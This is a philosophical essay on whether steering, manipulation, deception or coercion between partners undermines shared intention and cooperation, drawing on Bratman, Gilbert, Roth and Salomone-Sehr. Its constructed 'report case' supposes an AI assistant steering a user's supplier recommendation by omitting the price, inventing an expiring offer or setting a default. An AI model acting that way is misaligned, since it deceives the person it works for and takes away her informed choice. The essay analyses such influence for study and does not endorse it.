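# Whether steering or manipulating a person undermines their agency in collaboration

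## What it means to act together and to influence a partner

Joint action is something that two or more parties do together, such as playing a quartet or writing a report, as opposed to similar things that each does separately. People who act jointly constantly influence one another by making suggestions, raising objections, or sometimes acting without asking. Most of this influence is harmless, and some of it is the reason to work with someone else. But a partner can also lie, nag, threaten, or arrange things so that the other never notices there was a choice. Philosophers of action ask whether two people still act together when one has tricked or forced the other. In a largely separate literature, ethicists ask what manipulation is and when it is wrong. These questions arise in any working partnership, including one between a person and an AI assistant.

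### Joint and parallel action

The standard illustration of acting together comes from a 1990 paper by the philosopher John Searle, which Ludwig (2007) quotes in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People are sitting on the grass in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. Each intends to reach the shelter, independently of what the others intend or do. In a second case, dancers in the park perform an outdoor ballet whose choreography brings them all to the same spot. Their movements can match the runners' exactly, but only the dancers are acting together.

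The dancers and the runners would look the same on film, so Searle looked for the difference in what they intend. A dancer intends to run as part of what the company is doing, while a runner's intention does not refer to anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* adds that the runners may coordinate a little to avoid colliding, but that this does not make their running joint. Ludwig finds the same contrast in ordinary grammar. "We sang the national anthem" can mean that each of us sang it, perhaps years apart, or that we sang it together. If we sang it together, then each of us sang it, but the reverse does not follow.

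People also don't act together just because their contributions happen to fit. In another of Searle's examples, Smith pours the ingredients of a hollandaise sauce while Jones stirs. If Jones merely noticed the pouring and took the chance to stir, and Smith neither knows nor cares, they may produce a sauce, but they have not intentionally made it together. Jules Salomone-Sehr's *Cooperation* gives a commercial example. Investors who sell their shares separately may sink a company without acting collectively, whereas investors who sell in concert, as a boycott over human rights violations, do act collectively.

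Theorists disagree about what counts as acting together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows Margaret Gilbert's example of pedestrians who walk alongside each other on a crowded sidewalk, adjusting to avoid collisions, but are not yet walking together. Salomone-Sehr says that commuters in a crowded subway station clearly do something together, since they avoid collisions and share the space. The two claims are closer than they look, because people can jointly avoid bumping into each other without jointly going for a walk. There may also be joint actions that nobody intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions severe environmental damage that arises as a side effect of many separate projects, though it leaves open whether that is joint action.

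Still, if intentions are even part of what separates the dancers from the runners, influence between partners is a problem for the theory of joint action as well as for ethics, because a person who tampers with how a partner forms intentions is tampering with what may make the action shared.

### Agency, intentions and subplans

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. The sense that matters between human partners is slightly narrower. It is a person's capacity to form intentions for reasons and to act on them. A sneeze does not exercise this capacity, because the person's intentions did not produce it.

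On the account that Salomone-Sehr gives as common ground, an intention typically concludes practical reasoning and commits the person to a course of action. Someone who intends to do something ought to choose means likely to work, avoid new intentions that conflict with it, and not give up at the first surmountable obstacle. Bratman gives the example of planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. Having this plan leads him to look for an airline ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris, but it leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house. Most plans are partial in this way, because people cannot work out every detail in advance and often do better to wait for more information.

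The details they fill in later, such as how, when and with what, are called subplans. When two people act together, each forms subplans, and these have to fit. Suppose both intend to paint the house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They do not seem to share an intention to paint it. Philosophers say that subplans mesh when the partners can carry them all out together. Bratman also requires each partner to intend that the subplans mesh, so meshing by luck is not enough. Theories differ on how much more a shared intention requires.

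The partners' reasons, by contrast, can differ considerably. Legislators from rival parties may pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable, and Bratman likewise allows that two people can share a trip to Boston for different reasons. However, *Shared Agency* tentatively suggests that an overly manipulative motive, such as doing something with a person to control them better, might compromise the sharing. This suggestion concerns the motive for joining in, not the means a partner uses once the work is under way.

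Those means often affect subplans. After two people agree to paint the house, somebody still has to choose the colour, and their agreement doesn't specify how. One partner might argue for green, or he might just buy it. If he deliberately buys a colour the other has said she does not want, when others were available at a similar price, then in Salomone-Sehr's view he may undermine her sharing of even the intention to paint.

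### From persuasion to coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y. He first tries rational persuasion, which means offering reasons that she can examine and reject. If that fails, he can still influence her without force. He can charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about Y, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, though they might not all agree about every one. Roughly, manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and is suspected of misusing the person's reasoning, but its exact definition is disputed.

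Plenty of influence in this middle region looks innocent. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) describes nudges as initiatives that "steer people in particular directions" while allowing them to go their own way. Examples include reminders, GPS devices and default rules that enrol employees in a savings plan unless they opt out. Taxes and fines are not nudges, because they put a significant material cost on one of the options.

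Some nudges are harder to classify. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear the first. Purely factual information can also steer people. The choice of what to print on a nutrition label may shift a shopper's attention from taste to health. Sunstein responds to the charge of trickery by arguing that most nudges are in plain view and that telling people about a default does not generally appear to weaken its effect. He also grants that defaults work partly through inertia and that people may go along with them without much thought.

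Defenders of nudges also argue that a surgeon must present the figures somehow, so choosing how to present them cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other. This does not entitle a job candidate to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes, making the rival late for the interview. The example defeats the argument from inevitability, but it does not show that a surgeon who picks the encouraging figure is doing anything comparable to what the candidate does.

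Coercion, at the far end, is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two types. Physical coercion determines a person's bodily movements, as when someone pushes another to the floor. Volitional coercion arranges the situation so that the person must perform some act to avoid harm, as with the robber's "Your money or your life". A person pushed to the floor need not do anything, but the robber's victim weighs her options, forms an intention and acts on it for a good reason. If the robber still undermines her agency, as most people would say, then undermining agency must mean more than preventing its exercise.

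Kiener also reports that theorists disagree about whether a threat must be illegitimate to count as coercion. On "moralised" views, an employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, while one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not. Other theorists leave morality out of the definition and count both a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" and a robber's threat as coercive. The second definition has an advantage here because it lets us establish that a partner used coercion before asking whether the coercion was wrong.

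The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a spectrum of force that runs from outright compulsion through coercion and manipulation to persuasion, enticement and simple requests. The spectrum is useful, but it ranks influence only by pressure, and a lie told in a friendly voice may exert no pressure.

A neutral word is needed for the whole range. "Manipulation" usually carries a reproach, and "nudge" comes with a guarantee that the person remains free to choose otherwise. Steering means influencing a partner towards an outcome the influencer has selected, by any means, fair or unfair. Irving steers when he gives Tonya good reasons for X, and he steers when he plays on her guilt. A GPS device steers a driver only as to the route, since the driver has picked the destination. To establish that one partner steered the other is therefore to establish very little about whether anything went wrong.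 (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for editing a model's internal states, which is a different thing.)

### Three questions about influence

Steering a partner raises separate questions about whether the activity is still joint, whether it is still cooperative, and whether the person is wronged. These questions are easy to confuse in flagrant cases. In his lecture notes *Joint Action*, Butterfill separates the first two, asking whether coercion is compatible with joint action and whether all joint actions are cooperative. His test case is a walk at gunpoint in which the guns sustain each person's intention that they walk together, instead of replacing it. He doubts that intuitions about such examples can decide between theories, because rival coherent theories give different answers. On the second question, he quotes Bratman, who suggests in his 2014 book that some coerced activities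 may be shared and intentional although "cooperative" describes them badly. Bratman concedes that this involves a bit of "linguistic legislation", so part of the disagreement may be about words.

Answering the third question requires separate premises. *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes identifying manipulation from determining whether and why it is immoral, and the same distinction applies to influence in general.

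In an example that Salomone-Sehr takes from Bratman, Japanese troops and British prisoners of war build the bridge over the River Kwai. If they share the intention to build it, they build it together, but Salomone-Sehr argues that they do not cooperate, because of the troops' coercive power. The captors also plausibly wrong the prisoners, a judgment that rests on what captors may demand of prisoners, not on the two sides' plans. So even if two parties truly acted together, the one who steered the other may still have done wrong.

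### The report case

Most steering at work is much milder than this. Call the following constructed example the report case. A person and an AI assistant are drafting a recommendation to the person's employer on whether to buy from supplier A or supplier B. A is cheaper, B delivers faster, and the person has not made up her mind. The assistant favours B, in the thin sense that its output leans that way; the cause might be the evidence, its training, or an instruction from the company that operates it. It can do any of these:

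- (a) Argue openly for B, giving reasons that the person can dispute.
- (b) State only true facts that favour B. The draft covers B's delivery times in detail and leaves out the difference in price.
- (c) Invent urgency, for instance by telling her that B's offer expires tonight when it does not.
- (d) Write B into the draft as the default, so that the text already recommends B unless she changes it.

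Each of these is steering, and each could produce the same document under the same name. As with the runners and the dancers, we can't tell from the result how it came about. It might also matter whether she asked for a draft that takes a side, whether she would have noticed the missing price, and whether she knows of any instruction behind the assistant's leaning. It is also an open question whether an AI assistant can take part in joint action at all.

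Philosophical cases can test what follows from the concepts of joint action, cooperation and manipulation, and formal models can show what kinds of influence follow from given assumptions about a machine's goals. Neither can show how often such influence occurs. Experiments can measure whether people feel in control and whether an assistant shifts their choices, while tests and usage records can show what assistants do. These measurements can inform a judgment about whether anyone has been wronged, but they cannot settle it, because that is a moral question.

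## What deceived and forced partners show about shared intention

Philosophers test theories of shared intention mostly on invented cases, many of which involve a partner who lies to or threatens the other. A theorist proposes conditions for sharing an intention, someone describes a pair who meet some of them, and readers judge whether the pair act together. Many of the cases concern the conditions that Michael Bratman has proposed and revised over three decades.

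### Bratman's conditions

Take two housemates, Ana and Tom, who share an intention to paint their house. As Bratman now states his theory, five things are true of them:

1. Each intends that the two of them paint the house together. "Together" has a thin sense here, one that would also fit two strangers who happened to paint the same wall. With a richer sense the definition would be circular.
2. Each intends that they paint it partly by way of the other's intention that they do so. Bratman calls this interlocking.
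3. Each intends that they paint it by way of subplans that mesh, and by responding to one another as the work goes on.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does. Tom may not enjoy painting alone, or may need Ana to hold the ladder, or the two may have exchanged promises. Bratman calls this persistence interdependence.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so that each is in a position to know it.

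If these attitudes lead Ana and Tom to paint the house, with each responding to the other in ways that keep the job on course, they perform a shared intentional activity.

The theory requires neither a group mind nor a special kind of intention. Ana's intention includes Tom's part in the painting, so the ordinary requirements to take the means to her ends and to be consistent put rational pressure on her to help him if he needs it and not to get in his way. She would be irrational to hide his brushes. But these requirements protect only Tom's participation, and don't concern how he came to want to paint or whether Ana was honest with him about it.

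Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention and leaves open whether they are necessary. So in a case of force or fraud, such as a bully and his victim, the theory implies that the two act together if they meet all the conditions. If they miss one, the theory doesn't settle whether they do, because they might share an intention in some other way. To conclude that they don't, we have to judge that nothing else in the case makes up for the missing condition.

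Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a comment on Bratman's 2014 book, thinks Bratman's list of conditions is too long. People in a desperate situation might form interlocking intentions with little confidence that the others will persist, and so without common knowledge of where they all stand. If they carry the intentions out anyway, he argues, they have surely done the thing together intentionally. On his view, interlocking intentions and some degree of intended mesh make the action shared, while interdependence and openness only make the arrangement stable.

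### The mafia case

Bratman uses a kidnapping case to explain why Ana must intend that they paint by way of Tom's intention. Suppose you and I each intend that we go to New York together, and each of us plans to do it by throwing the other into the boot of a car. Each of us could truthfully say that "we" are going to New York. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) gives a version in which each person plans to twist the other's arm and force him along the street, and says "we are going for a walk".

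The first condition holds, since each of us intends the joint outcome, but the interlocking condition fails. I don't intend your intention to play a part in getting us to New York, because my plan would work just as well without it.

Interlocking concerns what a partner intends, so it can fail even when nobody uses force. Bratman imagines a stranger walking beside you down Fifth Avenue who would like to push you along but isn't strong enough. The stranger expects you to walk because you intend to, and adjusts his steps to yours, but he doesn't intend for you to walk because of your own intention. You therefore aren't walking together, even though you may never collide.

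Ludwig adds a version in which the victims cooperate most of the way. Two "wise guys" from rival crime families in Miami each have orders to bring the other to New York. Each has infiltrated the other's organisation, so each knows about the other's plan. Each invites the other to the same deserted lot, intending to overpower him there and confident of winning. Their plans fit together until they reach the lot, but they still don't share an intention to go to New York. So plans that fit together for part of the way can't be enough for a shared intention.

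Butterfill disputes what the kidnapping shows. In his lecture notes *Walking Together in the Tarantino Sense*, he considers a simpler theory, on which people act jointly when each intends that they do something together and these intentions are appropriately related to what they do. If the kidnapper succeeds, the victim's journey is unrelated to the victim's intention, so the simpler theory already excludes the case. If the kidnapper never uses the boot, it is unclear why his plan to use it should matter. This seems right as a criticism of the argument for interlocking intentions. But on either account, a kidnapper who succeeds does not go to New York together with his victim, because he transports the victim there without relying on the victim's agency.

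Butterfill's example of two gangsters who walk together, each holding the other at gunpoint, is a harder case because the guns work by giving each man a reason to walk. Butterfill thought this was obviously not a joint action, and was surprised when at least two people independently told him it was. They reasoned that each gangster acts intentionally and that coercion does not rule out joint action.

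### Coercion through the will

The prisoners on the River Kwai are in the gangsters' position, except that only one side has guns. We can apply Bratman's conditions to a single prisoner. He forms the intention that they all build the bridge because he is afraid of the guards. This is a real intention, since he works out where to find timber, rules out plans that would leave the bridge unfinished, and fits his work to that of the engineers. The officers need skilled work that they can't get by physically moving the prisoners, so they intend that the bridge be built through the prisoners' intentions. Both sides want their subplans to mesh. If either gave up, the other would have to as well, and everyone knows it.

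The prisoner is unusual in his reason for intending to build. Bratman's conditions place no limits on reasons, so a threat can supply one, just as a salary can. Bratman can therefore count some coerced activities as shared and intentional, but he reserves the term "shared cooperative activity" for a narrower class that excludes coercion and deception of this kind.

Coercing someone into a project is different from using force within it. In *Intentional cooperation*, Blomberg draws on an earlier paper by Bratman to set a minimum condition. People who share a cooperative intention cannot rationally and intentionally use physical force to make one another carry it out in a particular way. If we are walking together, I can't drag you down the path I prefer. In Bratman's terms, dragging you is inconsistent with intending that our subplans mesh. It is less clear that this reasoning rules out threats.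 If I say that you will regret taking the other path, and you therefore choose mine, our subplans mesh.

Not everyone accepts that people can share an intention without cooperating. Searle holds that the notion of a collective intention implies cooperation. In *Joint Action Lecture 08*, Butterfill uses this claim to construct an argument against Bratman. If sharing an intention implies cooperating, and people can meet Bratman's conditions without cooperating, then his conditions are not sufficient for sharing an intention. Butterfill doesn't endorse the argument, because Searle's premise needs support and nobody in the exchange has given an independent account of cooperation. According to Salomone-Sehr, Ludwig believes that people who carry out a shared intention thereby cooperate minimally, even if one coerced the other into doing his part. Ludwig and Bratman therefore agree that coerced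 people can act together, but disagree about whether doing so counts as minimal cooperation.

Roth (2014) reaches a third verdict in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*. He grants that a coercer and his victim share an activity in some sense, but says that it is "not fully shared". He compares the case to a man who hires a thug to beat him up if he misses an appointment. The man keeps the appointment intentionally, yet someone who always had to manage himself this way would be lacking something as an agent. The comparison makes it plausible that sharing comes in degrees, but Roth doesn't say how to measure them, so his verdict is hard to apply to pressure milder than a threat at gunpoint.

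### Partners who hide their reasons

A partner can also deceive someone only about why he is taking part. Suppose Tom paints the house because he hopes to sell his half of it, and he hasn't told Ana. They can still meet all of Bratman's conditions, because the openness condition covers their intentions to paint and how these depend on each other, but not the reasons behind them. Roth asks how forthcoming we have to be about our motives when we act with others, and observes that a strict answer would rule out many activities we want to count as shared.

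Larger deceptions get similar treatment. When Bratman discusses whether partners owe each other anything, he considers a person whose participation "in our shared intention arises from significant deception by me". He treats this as a hard case about obligation and takes for granted that the deceived person shares the intention.

The main published suggestion to the contrary is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's tentative remark, mentioned earlier, that an overly manipulative motive might compromise sharing. *Notes to Shared Agency*, which accompanies the 2012 version of the encyclopedia's entry, adds that perhaps the motive does no harm if the other participants understand it and are willing to act with you anyway. If so, hiding the motive seems to be more of a problem than having it.

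Suppose Tom is helping Ana paint the house so that she will feel indebted to him and do as he says next year. They still meet all of Bratman's conditions, and the painting may go exactly as it would have with an innocent partner. It seems more natural to say that they painted the house together and that Tom was using her than to deny that they painted it together. Denying it would require a further condition on motives, which the encyclopedia does not give. In some cases the motive may affect the work, for instance if Tom keeps Ana from doing her share so that she will owe him more. But then it is his intentions about the painting that cause the problem.

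### Velleman's problem

David Velleman has raised a difficulty that applies to honest partners as well. To intend something is to settle a practical question, so it seems I can intend only what I take to be mine to settle. If I intend that we have dinner together, I apparently take our having dinner to be mine to settle. But if we are to share the activity, you must decide whether to come. So shared activity seems to require each of us to have an intention that neither of us is entitled to.

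Roth distinguishes several worries here. One is about power, because if my intention settles what you do, you can no longer settle it yourself. Another is about authority, because I may be presuming a right to decide for you. And even if I have neither the power nor the right, believing that I have them fits badly with treating you as a partner.

A tyrant has the least difficulty intending what two people will do. Velleman writes that if you will do whatever I tell you, then what you will do is up to me, and I can form intentions about what "we" will do. He puts "we" in scare quotes because he doesn't think that this is sharing. The same would apply to someone who steered so effectively that the other person had no real say. He could easily intend the joint outcome, but the other person's lack of say would make it doubtful that the outcome was joint.

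Velleman's own solution is that each partner has a conditional intention: I intend that we walk, provided that you intend likewise. Neither intention settles whether we walk, but the two together do. Roth objects that two such intentions may settle nothing. If each depends on the other, then each depends on itself, and is as compatible with our staying at home as with our walking. He compares an intention to give you a thousand dollars so long as I don't snap my fingers in the next minute, which commits me to little because I can snap them whenever I like.

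Other theorists suggest that each partner intends only his own part. This avoids claiming that one partner settles what the other does, but it gives the other little protection. If my part in our walk is to walk at a certain pace, I can intend to do that and also intend to trip you. Describing my part as "my part in our shared walk" would exclude the tripping, but it assumes the notion of sharing that we were trying to explain.

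Bratman keeps the stronger intention, that we walk or dine or paint, and argues that I can have it without controlling you. I can intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon without controlling the weather, as long as I can reasonably predict sunshine. Similarly, I can intend that we paint the house if I have good reason to think that you will intend it too. Bratman says that because our intentions depend on each other, I can be confident that my intention will help lead you to intend that we paint, and you can be confident of the same about me. Each of us can then regard the joint activity as depending on our own decision, and he adds that you can still have control over your intentions.

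Bratman's answer requires Ana to have adequate grounds for confidence that Tom will agree, and a skilled manipulator has excellent grounds. She may be confident because she knows that Tom likes painting, but also because she knows that he can't bear to disappoint her, or because she has raised the subject in front of friends who will think badly of him if he refuses. The only limit in Bratman's answer is his remark that the partner keeps control of his own intentions. How much control Tom has when he can't bear to disappoint Ana is a question about manipulation, which the theory of shared intention does not answer.

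### Roth on prediction and authority

Roth thinks that relying on prediction is the wrong attitude to take towards a partner, and he gives an example of gentle steering. You and I both care about some political issue. I know that you would never get around to joining a demonstration by yourself, so I suggest lunch downtown and a film a couple of hours later. You freely agree to both. I have foreseen that the gap between them will be too short to get any work done, and that we will "come across" the protest. You join in, just as I predicted.

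I intended all along that we would attend the protest, and I had good reason to expect that we would. According to Roth, my intention still doesn't express a commitment to doing this with you. Even if I meant well, I treated you as part of the circumstances I could arrange and exploit. He says his complaint isn't a moral one, since you may not object to being there. He also concedes that if you keep marching and shouting beside me when you could easily leave, we eventually come to share the activity.

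The example is persuasive about the lunch and less so about prediction in general. Roth himself considers the explanation that I was not forthcoming about why I wanted lunch, and sets it aside because a demand for full disclosure would exclude too much. He also admits that some people don't share his intuition and find it precious. So he offers an argument that does not depend on it:

1. To form the intention that we do something, I have to rely on your having a matching intention that will be effective.
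2. Yours will be effective only if I intend our activity too.
3. So in checking whether I can rely on you, I end up predicting my own intention.
4. But if I have already predicted what I will intend, the question is closed, and there is nothing left for me to decide by deliberating.

This is a problem for the simple version of the predictive answer but, as Roth acknowledges, not for Bratman's. Bratman's version requires me to believe only that you will intend our activity if I do, and I can believe that while my own decision is still open. Roth still objects that I regard myself as settling what we do by intending it, but can't regard you as settling it in the same way, since that would require me to treat my own intention as given. He does not claim that this refutes Bratman, but it shows an asymmetry in a theory that was supposed to be symmetrical. The asymmetry is worst in someone who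 thinks of their partner only as a thing that will respond.

Roth appeals to authority instead of prediction. Suppose it is your birthday and I have agreed that you will choose where we eat. You choose an Indian restaurant, and we go. I act on your decision much as I would act on one I made myself last week, without weighing it against other options. This authority differs from a dictator's in two ways. It is usually mutual, so after you choose the restaurant, I may decide how we get there. It can also lapse. If I learn that you decided out of bias, or without considering my interests at all, I can revise or reject your decision.

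Roth thinks that my agreeing to let you decide isn't quite enough for us to share an activity. When I follow a navigator's instruction to turn left, I normally turn for the reasons behind it, such as getting on to the road that leads downtown, even if I haven't thought those reasons through. If I could never understand or endorse those reasons, I am merely doing what the navigator says, and I contribute too little for us to share the activity.

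Roth's view gives much stronger grounds than Bratman's for criticising someone who secures agreement by steering. If I steer you with a made-up reason, you can't be acting on my real reasons for the decision, because I have hidden them from you. If I have ignored your interests, I had no authority to settle the matter, and hiding my reasons keeps you from finding this out and objecting. This goes a little beyond Roth's own claims, since he doesn't discuss lies. He also calls his defence of the authority preliminary, so it is best treated as a promising account of what covert steering takes away from a partnership, with many details still missing.

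### Gilbert on coerced agreement

Margaret Gilbert starts from what partners owe each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, but a stranger on the same pavement is not. Gilbert considers this entitlement part of what it means to walk together.

Gilbert (2009) argues in *Shared intention and personal intentions* that people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to do something. An agreement is enough to create this commitment. If Gina asks whether they shall go to the library this afternoon and Harry says "Sure", they share an intention to go. Gilbert holds that an adequate theory must allow that people can share an intention without having matching personal intentions, that no party can cancel the shared intention unless the others concur, and that each party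 has an obligation to the others to act on it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert applies this to coerced parties too, holding that people are obligated to do their part even when their partners coerced them into joining. In a reply to Bratman's lecture, she explains that the obligations of joint commitment consist in the parties' standing to make demands of and rebuke each other, and are not moral requirements. The parties have this standing because they created the commitment together. A prisoner who agrees under threat to help build a bridge would therefore owe his captors his work in the sense that they have standing to demand it, but it wouldn't follow that he morally ought to do it. Whether it was wrong to coerce him is a separate question for moral theorists.

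Bratman doubts that the captors have any such standing. A master might insist that a slave acting with him may not stop without his permission. Bratman calls some claims of this sort "bluff", a word he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The claim that one person has an obligation to another is substantive and needs a principle to support it, and it is hard to think of a decent principle that would require the slave to get the master's permission. Where partners do have obligations, Bratman thinks ordinary morality explains them, for example through the principle that we should live up to expectations we have deliberately created in others. He also describes two admirers of Ayn Rand who each announce "no obligations" before singing a duet, yet still seem to sing it together.

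Gilbert responds that Bratman's partners are unreliable. She imagines a customer who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry tables and play quartets, and who compares those made by a "Bratman firm" and a "Gilbert firm". Each Bratman creature keeps its intention as long as its partner does, but any of them can change its mind and walk off. The customer chooses the Gilbert creatures, which understand that they can't do this.

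The parable shows why a person might want jointly committed partners, but not that people who act together are always jointly committed. According to the encyclopedia, many philosophers find the ban on unilateral withdrawal too strong. Bratman also seems to have the stronger argument about slaves. The master's standing to make demands would carry no moral weight, and the slave would have every reason to ignore it, so it is hard to distinguish from merely making demands. Gilbert can answer that the slave still sees a difference between the man he agreed to work with and a passer-by, but fear of the master would also explain that difference.

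This dispute affects how much a partner gains by steering the other into agreement. If Gilbert is right, getting someone to say yes is valuable however it is done, because the other person can no longer withdraw alone and can be rebuked for trying. On Bratman's view, the steerer gains only an intention, which the other person may drop on learning the truth. The steerer would then need moral grounds to complain about being let down, and has probably weakened those grounds by steering.

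### Covert influence on subplans

Partners who have already agreed to act together still have to work out the details, and Bratman gives an example of cheating at that stage. I intend that we go to New York, partly by way of your intention that we go. You intend to drive, but I intend to trick you into taking the train. Unlike the kidnapper, I rely on your intention to make the trip, so our intentions interlock. But I don't intend that our subplans mesh, because I mean to override yours. Ludwig regards the requirement that partners intend their subplans to mesh as one of the central insights of Bratman's account, since it captures a minimal cooperativeness that interlocking alone leaves out.

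But whether a deception fits Bratman's description depends on how it works. Suppose I tell you that our taxi is going to the car-hire office, but it takes us to the station, where I hurry you on to a train. This fits his description, because you planned to drive and I defeated your plan. Now suppose I tell you, falsely, that the motorway is closed, so you give up driving and decide to take the train. Our subplans now fit together perfectly, as I intended. I lied to get my way in both cases, but the second lie changed your subplan instead of bypassing it.

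The motorway lie seems to pass every one of Bratman's tests. We each intend the trip, by way of the other's intention, and each of us would stay at home if the other did. You know that I intend to go by train, and I know that you do. You don't know that I lied, but openness covers only the intentions we have, not where they came from. Mutual responsiveness is the condition most likely to fail, since one could say that I got rid of your plan to drive rather than responding to it. But Bratman requires responsiveness that tracks the joint activity, unlike that of two soldiers responding to each other's moves in a fight to the death, and my lie does keep the trip on course. He says that partners whose subplans conflict will normally adjust them, "perhaps by way of bargaining", but this describes what usually happens and doesn't forbid anything else. Since his conditions are sufficient, it follows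 that we travel to New York together intentionally. He can still deny that the trip is a shared cooperative activity, because I deceived you.

Ludwig rejects as too strong a stricter mesh condition that might exclude the liar, which would require that neither partner have any subplan that aims to subvert the other's. He thinks siblings can still do something together when they occasionally spoil each other's contributions in secret to avoid being outshone, without ever endangering the result. Mesh can also fail by accident. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each and misunderstand where Jake is to start, but still paint it together. Ludwig suggests that partners must intend something like being on the same page about their roles when they act, within a margin of error, though he admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line. The motorway lie would pass this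 test too, because you and I are on the same page when we board the train. And if Ludwig is right that sharing an intention doesn't require common knowledge, even hiding what I intend would not automatically disqualify me.

Gilbert's theory doesn't seem to exclude the liar either, because we expressed our readiness to go to New York and you agreed to go by train. Only Roth gives a reason to think that something is missing from the sharing itself, which is that you would reject my decision if you knew how I made it. Even he might allow that we share the journey to some extent.

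The report case can be tested in the same way by replacing the assistant with a human colleague, which sets aside whether a machine can have the intentions these theories require. The colleague invents the deadline, the person decides to recommend supplier B, and they finish the draft together, each relying on the other and adapting to what the other writes. By Bratman's conditions, they have written the report together. The same is true if the colleague uses one-sided facts or the default instead of inventing a deadline. When the person finds out, she can't plausibly deny that they wrote the report together, but she can say that the colleague wronged her, or that the colleague was not cooperating with her, which Salomone-Sehr's Agency Condition would imply if the lie undermined her agency.

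## Whether cooperation requires leaving each partner's agency intact

Someone who finds out that a colleague invented a deadline may complain that he wasn't really cooperating with her. To assess the complaint we need to know what cooperation is, which theories of shared intention mostly take for granted. Salomone-Sehr's 2022 paper in *Ethics* aims to capture the everyday notion. He proposes that people cooperate when they coordinate their activities without undermining one another's agency. He reaches this definition by arguing that sharing an intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation.

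### Cooperating without a shared intention

Theories of shared intention differ, so Salomone-Sehr starts from a minimum that he thinks they must all accept. If people share an intention, there is some goal or plan, possibly a vague one, that all of them roughly intend. Either each person has an intention with much the same content, as in Bratman's theory, or the group as a whole has one, as in Gilbert's. To show that cooperation doesn't need a shared intention, he has to find people who cooperate without meeting either condition.

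His main example is a large firm with many layers of management. A worker on the assembly line does what her job requires. She doesn't care about profits or know what her part is for, yet she cooperates with her co-workers and her boss. So the employees don't each intend the same thing. To rule out an intention held by the firm as a whole, he adds that the director hears reports from his staff but decides everything alone, according to his own preferences. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who think that groups can have intentions of their own, require a procedure that combines the members' attitudes, such as a hiring committee's votes on its selection criteria, and this firm has no such procedure. Gilbert requires people to create their joint commitment themselves and to act in light of it, but these employees took over roles that somebody else designed. Only the director has an intention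 that covers the whole operation. Even so, the director and his employees seem to cooperate, as long as nobody undermines anybody's agency.

The other example has no formal roles. Claude is climbing the wall at his gym when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise teaching, starts telling him which holds to grab. He isn't in the mood for company, but he doesn't want to upset her and knows she will soon leave for her own workout, so he follows her instructions. Dominique intends that she instruct and he climb accordingly, but Claude has no such intention. Their aims may differ even for a single hold. Dominique might name one that she believes is beyond his reach, to draw his attention to nearer ones for his next attempt, while he strains and grabs it because he wants some exercise.

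Salomone-Sehr also rejects the suggestion that they both intend something vaguer, such as having fun together. A goal vague enough for both to hold doesn't guide what either of them does, so it explains nothing. If the goal is specific enough to guide them, they no longer share it, because Dominique's fun lies in teaching and any fun Claude has lies in not hurting her feelings. They don't seem to have a joint commitment either, because Claude could climb down, say a polite goodbye and leave, and Dominique would have no standing to rebuke him.

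The firm is the more persuasive example, since one might say that Claude is only putting up with Dominique. But complying is cooperating in one ordinary sense, which the account is meant to include. Transport staff, for instance, might thank passengers for their cooperation in moving through a station in an orderly way. If this counts as cooperation, people can cooperate without caring about the project or each other, so shared aims can't be what separates cooperating with someone from using them.

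### Sharing an intention without cooperating

Azealia and Bryn play for the same football team and can score only together. Each can share the effort equally or try to outshine the other, which means contributing more and taking most of the applause. If one tries to outshine the other, who lets her, they are as likely to score as if they had shared the effort. If both try, they fail to coordinate and don't score, which is the worst result for both. Game theorists call this structure Hawk-Dove. The numbers below only rank the outcomes for each player. Azealia's number is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

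| | Bryn shares | Bryn outshines |
|---|---|---|
| **Azealia shares** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Azealia outshines** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Azealia doesn't try to outshine Bryn, and Bryn takes advantage of this. Azealia knows she is competitive, and that if she thinks of the move simply as scoring together, she will forget her role, try to outshine Bryn and ruin the chance. So she makes her lesser role part of what she intends. Both then intend to score through Bryn outshining Azealia, and this intention may well meet Bratman's conditions. Yet Salomone-Sehr judges that they aren't cooperating, because we usually contrast cooperating with taking advantage of someone else's cooperativeness.

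Searle has a possible reply, because he allows that an activity can be cooperative under one description and not under another. Two chess players cooperate in keeping to the rules but not in humiliating the loser. Similarly, Azealia and Bryn share the simpler intention to score, and nothing in that description is uncooperative. Salomone-Sehr thinks this reply achieves little and changes the example to block it. Suppose Bryn used threats before the match to make Azealia accept the lesser role. Then, however we describe their goal, it sounds wrong to call it cooperative in at least one ordinary sense of the word.

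The argument depends on this second version because, in the first, it is hard to say how Bryn undermines Azealia's agency. Bryn hasn't threatened or lied to her. Azealia can see what Bryn is doing and, given that, does better by yielding (1) than by competing (0). Bryn is greedy, but if this kind of greed undermines a partner's agency, so does a lot of hard bargaining.

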